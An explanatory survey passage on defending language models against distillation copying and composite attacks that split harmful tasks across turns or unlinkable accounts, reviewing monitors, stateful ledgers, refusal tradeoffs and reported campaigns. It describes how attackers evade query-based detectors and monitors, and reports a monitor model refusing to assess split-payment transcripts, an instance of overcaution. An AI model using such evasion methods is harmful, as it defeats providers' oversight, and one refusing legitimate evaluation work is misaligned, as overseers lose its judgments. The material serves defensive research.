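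Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA worked could evade it by sending additional queries, at least three to ten times as many as the original attack needed. PRADA therefore makes copying a model harder but doesn't prevent it.

### A limit on defences that only observe queries

Karchmer (2022) studied the whole class of defences that try to detect model copying from the statistical distribution of a client's queries. He calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers before they have reverse-engineered the model.

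A defence with both properties would be valuable because it would force copiers to send queries that look like an honest client's, and theorists believe that nobody can efficiently learn certain kinds of function from ordinary examples. But Karchmer proves that, if a particular cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient defence can be both complete and sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, and polynomial size means that the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

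The assumption concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Suppose someone secretly picks some positions in a string of bits, then publishes many random strings and states for each one whether the bits at those positions contain an odd number of ones. Ordinary algebra soon reveals the positions if every statement is true, but if each statement has a 10% chance of being false, every known method is too slow to be practical for long strings. Karchmer needs the "subexponential" version of the assumption, under which the problem can't be solved even by an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length but more slowly than exponentially.

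These statements look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the positions. A copier can use the same kind of secret to construct queries that look random to the detector but whose answers he can still decode. No efficient detector can then tell him apart from an honest client whose queries really are random.

The theorem means that a provider shouldn't expect a general guarantee from any statistical test on queries. It doesn't show that copying a language model is undetectable, because honest users write English, not random strings of bits, and nobody has proved that a copier could hide equally well among ordinary conversations. The theorem also covers only defences that analyse queries. A provider can still check who is paying, notice that many accounts become active at the same moment, or alter its answers.

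For composite attacks, which don't usually aim to reproduce a whole unknown function, it is at most a warning by analogy.

### Copying language models through thousands of accounts

Providers of language models now report large-scale copying through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

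In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies in China. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for the individual companies. For four of the operations, the reported totals allow a rough average per account:

| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three companies named in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | 670 |
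| Alibaba, May to July | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million | 43,000 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot AI, forwarding its own customers' requests over ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | 56 |

A simple limit on volume might have caught a typical account in the Alibaba campaign, but not one in the last row, which sent fewer than six queries a day. Chen's detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything and PRADA needs more than 100 distances, so either would barely have begun checking such an account. Most of the requests would also have looked ordinary because, according to Infobae, customers of Moonshot AI's Kimi models had typed them without knowing that Claude would answer.

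Repetition helped expose some campaigns, but only when Anthropic looked across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for help with data analysis that seems harmless alone but arrived in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the accounts in the Alibaba case all used one fixed prompt to extract the model's reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute the activity to a single effort.

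Other signals were largely unrelated to the queries' content. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with coordinated timing. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to trace accounts to particular companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

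The NSA, CISA and FBI gave similar advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). They recommend looking for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription and for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. They also recommend comparing activity across model providers and cloud platforms, since the companies spread their requests over several of them.

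Chen's detector would do little to deter campaigns like these. Having to open 288 accounts might well discourage someone who wants one altered picture, but it would not stop a company that can obtain thousands. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Banning accounts one at a time has limited effect on such a network because the network replaces each banned account with a new one.

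Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic holds the logs and made the attributions itself. Its February account includes no false-positive rate, so nobody can tell how many honest customers looked similar. The number of campaigns it missed is also unknown. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported that Anthropic couldn't say precisely how much the three companies had gained, and that none had yet replied to a request for comment.

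Other sources offer some support. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The US agencies name six companies, five of which are also among Anthropic's seven. But their advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out.

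### Why similarity is not enough

A distillation campaign fits the definition of a composite attack, but it takes thousands or millions of answers, so its queries may repeat many times. Most tasks that a provider wants to protect need far fewer answers, and an attacker can get them with a few different queries that a detector looking only for repetition would miss.

The same is true of the abstract task h. One query might concern file formats, another scheduling and a third statistics. An encoder that places similar texts close together will place these far apart, so the distances between them will look like those between the queries of any user with varied interests. Raising the threshold enough to catch them would also flag a large share of honest accounts.

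The payroll case is an exception, because the manager's two requests are nearly identical. A similarity detector that needed only one similar earlier query might link them. It would also link the requests of every accountant who asks for the same total each month, because it measures how alike the requests are, not whether subtracting one total from the other would reveal a salary.

Detectors for composite misuse can still keep a history for each account and set a threshold from ordinary traffic, but they have to assess what a new answer would add to the earlier ones, no matter how different the queries look.

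## Following one conversation: what a monitor must remember

Detection is easiest when a monitor sees every query from one attacker, in order. The monitor then only has to work out what to remember and how to judge it, not which accounts belong to the same attacker. La Malfa and colleagues first work out what a monitor would have to remember if it could recognise harm perfectly, and then how its guarantees weaken when it makes mistakes.

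### Why recent prompts are not enough

Suppose a manager starts a conversation by entering the combined pay of everyone except the new employee, 4,050,000, and asking the assistant to put it in a table. Later he asks for the annual total including her, and he can subtract the first figure from the answer to get her salary. A second manager, who doesn't know the others' combined pay, asks about the holiday calendar and then sends exactly the same request for the annual total because he is preparing a budget.

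La Malfa and colleagues call a request like this an ambiguous fragment. Their definition compares two sequences of prompts that end in the same prompt x, one from an honest user and one from an attacker. In the honest sequence, an answer to x is useful and a refusal makes the conversation worthless. In the attacker's sequence, an answer to x completes the harm and a refusal prevents it. On its own, x is harmless whatever the answer. These conditions must hold however the defender (the model together with its monitor) replied to the other prompts, because attackers control their prompts but not the replies.

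The earlier argument against stateless monitors then applies. The attacker can send his whole sequence of prompts whatever replies he gets, so no earlier reply can keep him from reaching x. Since x gets an answer with the same probability p in both conversations, preventing every attack means never helping the honest user.

The definition of an ambiguous fragment excludes the request for C in the abstract task h, because answering it does no harm if the defender has already refused A. A weaker result still holds for a stateless monitor, which decides each request afresh. Suppose it allows answers to A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An attacker who asks for each piece once succeeds with probability abc, which is zero only if the monitor always refuses at least one piece. To rule out the attack, the provider therefore has to deny one piece to everybody, but it can choose the piece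 that honest users need least and answer the other two freely.

La Malfa and colleagues prove that reading a fixed number of recent prompts, such as the last ten, is not enough in general when the conversation is longer than that. Suppose the two managers' conversations each last 20 turns, end with the request for the annual total, and differ only in the opening prompt. A monitor that reads at most the last 19 prompts gets the same text from both conversations, so it must use the same p for both.

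The window in this theorem contains only prompts. If it also contained the defender's replies, the defender could restate the important facts in every reply, keeping them in the window after the original prompts had left it. But the replies would then serve as a running record.

The theorem shows that for every window there is a conversation that defeats it, but not how often this happens. A provider can easily let a monitor read all of a 20-turn chat, so the limit matters more for agents that work for days, or for a customer's history over several months.

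### The watchman

La Malfa and colleagues propose a running record, which they call a watchman. It holds a state w that it updates at every turn:

wₜ = δₜ(wₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where yₜ₋₁ is the defender's previous reply, xₜ is the new prompt and δₜ is a fixed rule. The defender then decides what to do from xₜ and wₜ alone. A watchman whose state never changes amounts to a stateless monitor, and one that stores all the text has perfect recall. The useful designs lie in between. For h, the state could be the set of pieces the user has obtained, so a capability ledger is one kind of watchman.

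What the state must preserve depends on exactly what counts as unsafe. A history is unsafe to answer if answering the current prompt could lead to harm even if the defender refused everything afterwards. When a user who has only A asks for B, it is safe to answer, because the defender can still refuse C. Once the user has A and B, answering a request for C is unsafe, but answering a question about the weather is still safe, so an exact monitor doesn't have to refuse everything the user asks for the rest of the conversation.

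A defender never fails if the watchman never assigns the same state to a safe history and an unsafe one, and the defender refuses exactly when the state is unsafe. In any conversation, the state was safe when the defender answered its last prompt, and it refused everything later, so by the definition of "safe" no harm can have followed. If it answered nothing, no harm follows as long as refusals are harmless.

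For this defender to be useful as well, the theorem needs two further conditions. First, whenever an honest user needs an answer, the history must be safe to answer, a condition La Malfa and colleagues call benign completeness. Second, there must be a single reply that helps every honest user who reaches the same prompt and state. Under additional assumptions, such as help adding up from turn to turn, they prove that no other defender with zero failures helps honest users more.

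Benign completeness is the most doubtful of these conditions. An auditor who needs both payroll totals violates it, as does a student who needs A, B and C. If the auditor's conversation is identical to the manager's, even a watchman with perfect memory can't tell them apart, and the argument about p applies again to the whole conversation. A watchman therefore helps the many people who need one or two pieces, but not those who legitimately need the complete set.

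The assumption that refusals are harmless can also fail. In the database example with three secret numbers, the auditor's refusal revealed that c = 9. The requirement of a single helpful reply is less restrictive in practice than it seems, because the model can read the conversation when it writes its answer, even if the monitor keeps only a short state. The model can therefore answer a prompt such as "make it shorter", which has no good answer without the earlier text.

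### What exact memory and exact judgement cost

An exact watchman may need a separate state for every combination of relevant pieces. Suppose that, after processing the replies, a watchman for h is in the same state for a user who has obtained only A and for another who has obtained only B. Both users now ask for B and then C. The request for B updates both states in the same way, so they are still identical when the users ask for C. But C completes h for the first user and is safe for the second, so the watchman must be wrong about one of them.

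The same argument works for any two different combinations, so m relevant pieces require 2^m states. For 20 pieces that is 1,048,576 states, but the watchman can represent them all with a list of 20 yes-or-no entries, which takes only 20 bits of memory. In the proof by La Malfa and colleagues, a piece counts once the user has asked for it, even if the defender refused, but the reasoning also works if a piece counts only once the user has obtained it.

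Judging the stored material can take much more work than storing it, because a monitor that knows nothing about the harm predicate may have to test every subset. Even with an oracle that never misjudges a subset, the monitor may need 2^N calls for N items, since the last untested subset could be the only harmful one. Choosing subsets at random barely helps, because even a monitor that is allowed to give the wrong answer up to a third of the time still needs at least 2^N/3 calls on average in the worst case, or about 350,000 for 20 items.

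One call to a language model is enough if adding messages to a conversation can never make it less harmful. Monitors that use a single call to get a verdict on the whole conversation rely on this usually unstated assumption.

A provider may also have to learn which fragments matter. La Malfa and colleagues consider a list of n known fragments, of which an unknown subset is harmful when complete. Given labelled conversations, a simple program can estimate this subset by keeping only the fragments that occur in every harmful conversation. With 100 fragments, about 7,400 labelled conversations are enough to bring the program's error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, if future conversations resemble them.

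Attackers have no reason to send conversations that resemble the examples, so a provider may want to identify the harmful subset exactly. Suppose the subset contains 10 of the 100 fragments, and no labelled conversation contains more than 20. By the paper's lower bound, identifying the subset with 99% probability takes at least 93 million labelled conversations. If the provider could test conversations containing all but one of the fragments, 100 tests would be enough, because each would show whether the omitted fragment was necessary. Experts in a task can often write down the necessary pieces directly, which is another argument for a catalogue.

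### Errors over a long conversation

Real monitors make mistakes. Let δ_FN be the largest probability, over all unsafe histories, that a monitor classifies the history as safe. La Malfa and colleagues prove that over N turns

P(failure) ≤ N × δ_FN.

Harm can occur only if the monitor lets through an unsafe history on at least one turn. The chance of such a miss is at most δ_FN on each turn, so the chance of harm is at most the sum of δ_FN over all turns. With 20 turns and a miss rate of 1%, this bound is 20%. If the history were unsafe on all 20 turns and the errors were independent, the actual probability would be 18.2%. Keeping the bound at 1% over 20 turns would require a miss rate of 0.05% per turn.

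A provider can't take δ_FN from an ordinary test, because a 1% miss rate on a benchmark is an average and δ_FN describes the hardest case. A monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same text misses a given history either always or never, so if it misses even one, δ_FN is 1 and the bound is useless. La Malfa and colleagues give the extreme example of a monitor that calls everything safe. If 0.1% of the test conversations are unsafe, this monitor is 99.9% accurate even though every attack succeeds.

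The same caution applies to methods for setting a monitor's threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues study a monitor that raises an alarm when an external model's score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, a statistical method for keeping a chosen error rate below a limit. On mathematical reasoning and red-teaming data, this simple monitor was competitive with more complicated sequential tests. The threshold still depends on the data used to calibrate it, and an attacker may look for conversations that those data don't cover.

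False alarms, by contrast, need not take away a larger share of the help as a conversation gets longer. If a monitor wrongly refuses at most 5% of the turns on which an honest user needs an answer, the user keeps at least 95% of the help. This assumes that help adds up over the turns and that the user can continue after a refusal. If a false alarm ended the conversation and occurred independently on 5% of turns, it would cut short 64% of honest 20-turn conversations. A monitor for long conversations should therefore refuse single answers where it can, and leave decisions about closing accounts to a slower process.

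### Training defenders by self-play

La Malfa and colleagues also experimented with self-play, in which one copy of a model attacks, another defends, and both learn from the outcome. OpenAI used self-play to train an attacking model, GPT-Red, which it then used in training GPT-5.6. If the game rewards only safety, the defender can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the training must also include honest conversations.

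The researchers started from 915 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and held out 100 of each for testing. They trained small sets of additional weights for three openly available models and left the original weights unchanged. Conversations lasted three turns, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The experiment tested training for defenders that could read the whole conversation, not a monitor that keeps only a compact record of it.

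The table shows the results against an untrained attacker, averaged over three saved versions of each trained defender. WildJailbreak is a public collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

| Model and test | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Benign refusals, before | Benign refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, held-out prompts | 17.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
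| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, WildJailbreak | 15.4% | 7.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, held-out prompts | 63.0% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, WildJailbreak | 42.1% | 36.2% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, held-out prompts | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |

On the held-out prompts, Qwen's attack success rate more than halved with almost no additional refusals, but the harmless prompts in that test came from the same templates as the harmless training prompts. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell by 8.1 percentage points and refusals of harmless prompts rose by 5.3 points. If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, these rates would mean about 6,500 additional refusals of honest users for each attack prevented. The real ratio would be lower because ordinary traffic contains far fewer prompts that resemble harmful ones than WildJailbreak does, but nobody has measured it.

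The trained Qwen defender also refused more often on the first turn, when no set of fragments can be complete. In attacks based on WildJailbreak, its refusal rates over the three turns were 27%, 43% and 54% before training and 42%, 62% and 74% after. This suggests that it became more cautious in general as well as better at noticing what had accumulated. Gemma's pattern is closer to the theoretical ideal. Its refusal rate hardly changed on the first turn, from 3% to 2%, but rose from 7% to 22% on the third.

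The strongest version of the Qwen defender kept most of its advantage against a trained attacker. On 1,040 harmful goals, that attacker succeeded 23.5% of the time against the original model and 10.9% of the time against the trained defender. The defense transferred unevenly to Crescendo, the escalation method. Gemma's failure rate fell from 73% to 61%, while Qwen's went from 28% to 27%, a difference that could easily be chance.

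The judges limit what one can conclude from any of these figures. A judge that is a copy of a model may share that model's blind spots. The researchers also used model judges both to reward the defenders in training and to score them in the test, so a defender could improve partly by learning which failures its judge misses. DeepSeek judged its own conversations so poorly that the researchers had to replace it with Qwen. The paper's main text also presents AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, as a test on unfamiliar data, but an appendix states that 475 of its 520 goals were in the training set.

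### Judges that read a cumulative record

The simplest working design stores the conversation and, at each turn, asks a language model whether the requests so far are harmful in combination. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed such a sequential monitor in 2025, together with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks split into subtasks. The monitor meets the theory's memory requirement because it keeps every prompt. It makes only one call per turn, so it relies on the assumption that harm grows with the collection of prompts. Its weak point is that the language model is not a perfect oracle and can give the wrong verdict.

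Rereading the record also takes more computation as the conversation grows. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), a judge that rereads everything at each turn reads 210,000 tokens, while one that reads each turn once reads 20,000. Reusing earlier computations can reduce the extra work, but a compact state would avoid most of it.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Turn Too Late* that the monitor by Yueh-Han and colleagues has to guess how much the model revealed, because it reads only the user's queries. If a manager asks for both payroll totals, he learns the salary from exact figures but very little from figures rounded to the nearest million. A monitor that sees only the questions must treat these two conversations alike, so it either blocks the harmless one or allows the harmful one. An advantage of reading only the queries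 is that, as with a simulatable auditor, the monitor's refusals can't reveal anything about the answers.

Some monitors reduce the record to a number. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes several, including one called THRD that combines the risk of each turn with the history and gives older turns less weight. It also cites an analysis showing that the average risk per turn is insufficient by construction. For example, if A, B and C each score 0.1, the average is 0.1 whether a user has asked for all three or for A three times, but only the first user can complete h. Giving older turns less weight adds the problem of the fixed window. If the weight halves at every turn, a fragment from 20 turns ago counts for about a millionth of its original score.

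A written state can preserve more. In *TRACE* (2026), a judge records the warning signs at each turn and where they appeared, and chooses from a graded set of actions. In one example, a conversation narrows from general cybersecurity to particular ways of evading defences. The judge chooses "caution" over a stronger response because a normal, helpful answer to the current question would not contain operational instructions. However, the warning sign it records is gradual escalation, and a composite attack may not escalate.

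### Blocking the answer that completes the set

Shen and colleagues built a monitor, TurnGate, that reads the whole conversation and the model's draft answer before the user sees it. TurnGate looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the answer would give a capable person enough information to achieve a harmful goal g. They call this the closure turn, t*. If no answer ever completes the goal, t* is infinite, even if the user was trying to do harm. The training objective depends on when the monitor blocks:

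| Conversation | When the monitor blocks | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| t* is infinite | Never | Reward |
| t* is infinite | At any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |
| t* is finite | At t* | Reward |
| t* is finite | Before t* | Smaller penalty the closer the block is to t* |
| t* is finite | After t*, or never | Penalty for a miss |

One version of the penalty for early blocking is proportional to 1 − η/t*, where η is the turn at which the monitor blocks and t* is the closure turn. If the eighth answer would complete the set, blocking the sixth incurs a quarter of the full penalty. Early blocking is penalised because, before the closure turn, an honest person could be having the same conversation.

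The data come from an automated attacker that explores many conversations with commercial models and backtracks when it gets a refusal. After each answer, an evaluator decides whether the collected information is sufficient, which determines t*. For both chemistry and cybersecurity, the dataset contains 20 conversations from each of 200 harmful and 200 harmless starting prompts, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations. The harmless ones use similar technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't score well just by reacting to certain words. But the 8,000 harmful conversations cover only 400 different goals.

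TurnGate is a fairly small model, Qwen3-4B, that Shen and colleagues trained first on the labelled turns and then with reinforcement learning. They report that it detects harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while keeping unnecessary refusals low, and that this advantage carries over to other fields, attack methods and target models.

The closure turn is close to the theory's first unsafe turn. In the theory, a history is unsafe if any substantive answer could complete the harm. TurnGate improves on this by judging the answer the model has drafted, so it can let a vague one through. TurnGate reads the whole conversation, so memory doesn't limit it. It learns from the evaluator's labels to separate safe histories from unsafe ones, approximating the exact separation in the theory, so it will also learn the evaluator's mistakes about what a capable person needs.

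The choice of data determines how the tests handle benign completeness. Every conversation that grew from a harmless prompt has an infinite t*, so the tests measure whether TurnGate can separate honest goals from harmful ones that use similar language. They include no case in which a student collects exactly the same information as an attacker.

A monitor that waits for the last piece also has little room for error, because it fails if it misses t*, while one that blocks earlier has several chances to stop the attack. For a very dangerous goal, a provider could reduce the penalty for early blocking and accept more refusals. The experiments end the conversation after a block, so they don't show what happens when a user continues after a refusal, which is when the limit of N × δ_FN matters. The provider also has to generate each answer in full before TurnGate can approve it, which delays the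 reply and wastes computation when TurnGate blocks the answer.

### Separating the record from the verdict

A monitor that can see the whole record may still use it badly. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of AI agents that read a user's emails and pay the user's debts. In some transcripts, the agent breaks a rule, for example by paying the wrong person. The monitors gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The paper defines the "suspicion gap" as the difference between the average scores for malicious and benign transcripts.

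The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant material and created 20 for each combination of six length ranges and three positions of the violation. Each malicious transcript had a benign counterpart that differed only in the violation. Standard monitors, which check the whole transcript for suspicious behaviour, did worse as the transcripts grew. Beyond 30,000 tokens, they sometimes rated benign transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones. Beyond 50,000, the gap between the ratings of malicious and benign transcripts was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model tested.

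Yang and colleagues divided the work between two calls to a model. In the first, the model reads the transcript and writes a neutral ledger of relevant facts, such as who received money and how much. In the second, it assigns the score using only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, this raised the gap on transcripts of over 50,000 tokens to more than 1.5 points. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven models, gained little on the harder tasks.

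The violation most like a composite attack was an agent splitting one prohibited payment into several smaller ones. The standard monitor often refused to assess these transcripts because the model treated the question as a request to help with money laundering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused for every such transcript of up to 40,000 tokens. The neutral ledger avoided these refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second call gave them a low score.

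The comparison favours the ledger somewhat, because the researchers wrote separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, while the standard monitor received only a general description of suspicious behaviour. A gap between averages doesn't show how many benign transcripts would exceed a particular threshold. The monitors also tracked an agent's actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about people who question a chatbot.

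In the terms of La Malfa and colleagues, the ledger is the watchman's state and the second call supplies the label "safe" or "risky". As the split payments show, exact separation can fail when the ledger omits the detail that makes a pattern suspicious, because a safe history and an unsafe one then look the same to the judge. The extracting model also rereads the whole transcript, so the ledger isn't a true running state. A version that updated the ledger at each turn and discarded the text would use less compute, but it would have to recognise a relevant fact when it first appeared. If A's importance became clear only after the user asked for C, the record of A might already be gone.

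## Deciding which queries belong together

When a monitor follows a single conversation, the queries are already grouped. But if an attacker spreads a composite attack over several accounts, the provider first has to decide which queries to judge as a set. It can see when two queries come from the same account or network address, but not when two users compare their answers offline.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish an access coalition from a linkable group. An access coalition is the people who can pool the answers. A linkable group is a set of queries that the provider can tell come from the same source, using accounts, timing, routing and other metadata. An attacker with three accounts that the provider can't link is one coalition spread over three groups. Forty employees who share a company login form one group, but if they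 never exchange answers, they are forty coalitions. A provider that keeps a capability ledger for each group will miss the attacker. It will also raise a false alarm about the company once the employees have together asked for every piece of a protected task.

### Why the logs can't settle it

When three accounts ask for the pieces A, B and C of the abstract task h, the provider's records can be the same whether the accounts belong to one attacker or to three strangers. Sun and colleagues prove that any monitor must then act identically in both cases. The first query is the same, so the monitor makes the same decision about it. The log before the second query is then also the same, so the second decision is too, and likewise for the third. If the monitor uses random numbers, the proof assumes they are the same in both cases. If the monitor releases all three answers, the attacker completes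 h in the first case and nobody does in the second.

Further analysis of the logs doesn't help. The provider could inspect the model's internal activations, read its draft answers or have a larger model summarise the traffic, but it would get the same results in both worlds because all of these derive from the same queries. Better analysis can help a monitor judge what a query supplies, but not who will receive the answer.

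The theorem covers only the cases in which honest users would have left the same logs, so a monitor can still detect some pooling. If an attacker opens his accounts in one batch or writes every query in the same style, his logs will differ from those of three strangers, and the monitor can use the difference.

### The smallest set of refusals

A provider could try to stay safe no matter who is pooling answers. Suppose it receives two queries for A, three for B and four for C, all from different accounts. Any query for A, together with any for B and any for C, would complete h, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 dangerous combinations. Sun and colleagues represent this as a completion hypergraph, in which each query is a point and each edge is a minimal set of queries whose answers complete a task. Each edge in this example joins three points, rather than two as in an ordinary graph.

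To be safe in every possible world, the provider has to refuse at least one query in each of the 24 combinations. Refusing both queries for A is enough. Refusing any single query is not, because at least one query for each piece would still get an answer. The smallest blocking set therefore has two queries, and in general it consists of all the queries for the piece with the fewest queries. If the nine accounts belong to nine honest strangers, the provider has refused two of them without preventing an attack.

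A provider that answers queries as they arrive may have to refuse more of them than one that sees the full list in advance. Suppose it keeps one ledger for all users and refuses only a query that would complete h. If the queries for A and B arrive first, it answers all of them and then has to refuse all four for C. In a test on 2,167 benign queries, Sun and colleagues found that using this kind of ledger led to 22.4% being refused, while 17.1% would have been enough with the full list. A provider that already knew which piece honest users request least could avoid the extra refusals by refusing that piece from the start.

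### The price of stopping an attack

Suppose the provider accepts that some attacks will succeed and wants to know how many honest queries it must refuse to stop a given share of them. Honest users send 30 queries for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, and an attacker sends one for each. The 60 honest queries are matched benign queries, since they ask for the same capabilities as the fragments. Assume the provider cannot tell from the logs which of the 11 queries for C is the attacker's. If it refuses the attacker's query with probability c, it must refuse each of the other ten with the same probability, so it refuses 10c honest queries on average. Getting the same protection by refusing queries for B or A would mean refusing 20c or 30c honest queries. The provider therefore refuses the fewest honest queries, for a given level of protection, by refusing every query for C with some probability and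 answering everything else.

For a whole catalogue of tasks, the result is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

ASR is the attacker's success rate on the task that the provider protects worst. B is the average number of matched benign queries that the provider refuses during the attack. D is the number of matched benign queries for the piece of each task that has the fewest, summed over all tasks. If h is the only task, D is 10, and refusing an average of five matched benign queries halves the attacker's success rate. No monitor can do better under these assumptions, even with a complete history and perfect knowledge of what each query supplies.

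Sun and colleagues built a catalogue of 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign queries, for which D is 1,998. Refusing 1% of the benign queries gives B = 114, so the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time. Stopping every attack requires refusing 17.5%. A provider willing to leave some tasks unprotected can refuse fewer benign queries by protecting only the tasks whose rarest piece few honest users want. Protecting the quarter of tasks that need the fewest refusals means refusing only 2.2%.

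So far the attacker has asked for each piece once. If everyone who gets a refusal can try again, up to R attempts in total, the formula becomes

ASR = max(0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])).

Here β is the share of benign queries, including repeated ones, that the provider refuses. d is like D, except that it adds up shares of honest users' original requests instead of numbers of queries. With d = 0.25 and β = 0.01, the attacker succeeds 96% of the time with one attempt and 99.2% with five. To withhold a piece from an attacker who tries five times, the provider has to refuse all five attempts. It can't tell the attacker from the honest users, so it has to refuse all of their attempts too, and each denial takes five refusals instead of one.

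Much of this difference comes from counting refusals instead of people. In the five-attempt example, only 0.2% of honest requests remain unanswered after all five attempts. If the provider were willing to leave 1% unanswered, the attacker's success rate would be 96% for any number of attempts. Sun and colleagues give both formulas. A provider that reports a refusal rate should say which kind it means.

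### When honest users come back

The provider can do much better if honest users return in groups that it recognises. Suppose the people who need C are mostly accountants who ask for it every month from the same accounts. The provider can refuse each account's first request for C and answer later ones. An accountant who asks monthly for two years is refused once in 24 requests, while an attacker who makes only one request from a new account gets no answer.

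When Sun and colleagues placed the honest users in stable groups, a rule of this kind stopped every one-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of the matched benign queries. When each honest user also appeared only once, stopping every attack again meant refusing 17.5%. Across 800 random groupings between these extremes, with refusals limited to 1%, the median success rate of one-attempt attacks was 80%, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 36% and 91%. Retrying helped the attacker even with stable groups, the defender's best case. Under the same 1% limit, the attacker's success rate was 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

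Nobody outside the providers knows which grouping is realistic, because public collections of conversations don't show who returns from which account. A provider could estimate this from its own logs by measuring how often a query for a sensitive piece comes from a new customer. The rule also concentrates its refusals on newcomers, such as a student who opens an account to ask one question.

### How ten policies performed

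The formulas assume perfect recognition of the pieces, so Sun and colleagues also replayed the attacks against actual monitors. The 91 tasks have 365 pieces. The researchers counted a benign query as matched only if the service's answer to it passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attacker's query. They also added ordinary queries from public collections and allowed a monitor to refuse at most 1% of the matched benign queries and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

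They tested ten policies. One blocked nothing, eight were monitors that a provider could run, and one had exact data on which piece each query supplied. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit. The table gives results for attackers who made one attempt. The last row shows a reference policy, outside the ten, that also had data on who would pool the answers.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign queries refused |
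|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best monitor within both limits, in the main test | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact ledger for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| Exact ledger for all users together, in the main test | 0% | 22.3% |
| Reference policy that sees access coalitions | 0% | 0% |

The two exact ledgers recognise the pieces equally well and differ only in whose answers they add up. The first treats one attacker's accounts as separate users, and the second combines the answers given to thousands of unrelated honest users. The reference policy avoids both errors because it is given information missing from the logs, namely which accounts belong to the same person.

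The tests used 11 families of tasks that were not in the monitors' training data. When matched benign queries were most plentiful, every policy within the limits let attackers complete at least 99% of tasks with one attempt and all tasks with two. Attackers who could learn from earlier decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers with a fixed strategy.

Four of the eight monitors in these tests used a two-billion-parameter language model as a judge, and it read only the first 400 characters of each query. The benign queries were typically more than 6,000 characters long and opened with background text. For 2,488 of the 2,491 benign queries in the main test, the judge saw none of the actual request. The replay is therefore poor evidence of how well a strong monitor could recognise the pieces. The exact ledgers are a better test because they recognise every piece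 and still don't solve the grouping problem.

The 1% limit is also a choice. In one replay, matched benign queries made up 0.061% of all benign traffic. An exact ledger for all users would refuse about a quarter of them, which is 0.0155% of benign traffic, or 1,550 queries a day at a service that answers ten million. A provider might well accept that to protect against a very dangerous task. Sun and colleagues prefer to report the share of matched queries refused, because the share of all benign traffic refused depends on how much unrelated traffic there is. In another replay, the same ledger would refuse 1.3% of all benign traffic. An average over all traffic also hides that the refusals fall on the people who need the piece for their work.

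### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas require each of the matched queries to be equally likely to be the attacker's. In the replay, the researchers ensured this by rotating which query was treated as the attacker's and keeping everything else fixed. Otherwise, a monitor could have scored well by accident. A simple text classifier separated the original attack queries from the benign ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999, because the benign ones shared a stock opening. After the researchers deleted the background text, its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

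The rotation makes the test fair, but it also prevents the experiment from finding any difference between real attackers and honest users. Some real attackers do stand out, such as the DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods. But the copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 accounts. The tasks in this catalogue have only two to six pieces, so an attack on one of them leaves far fewer traces to compare.

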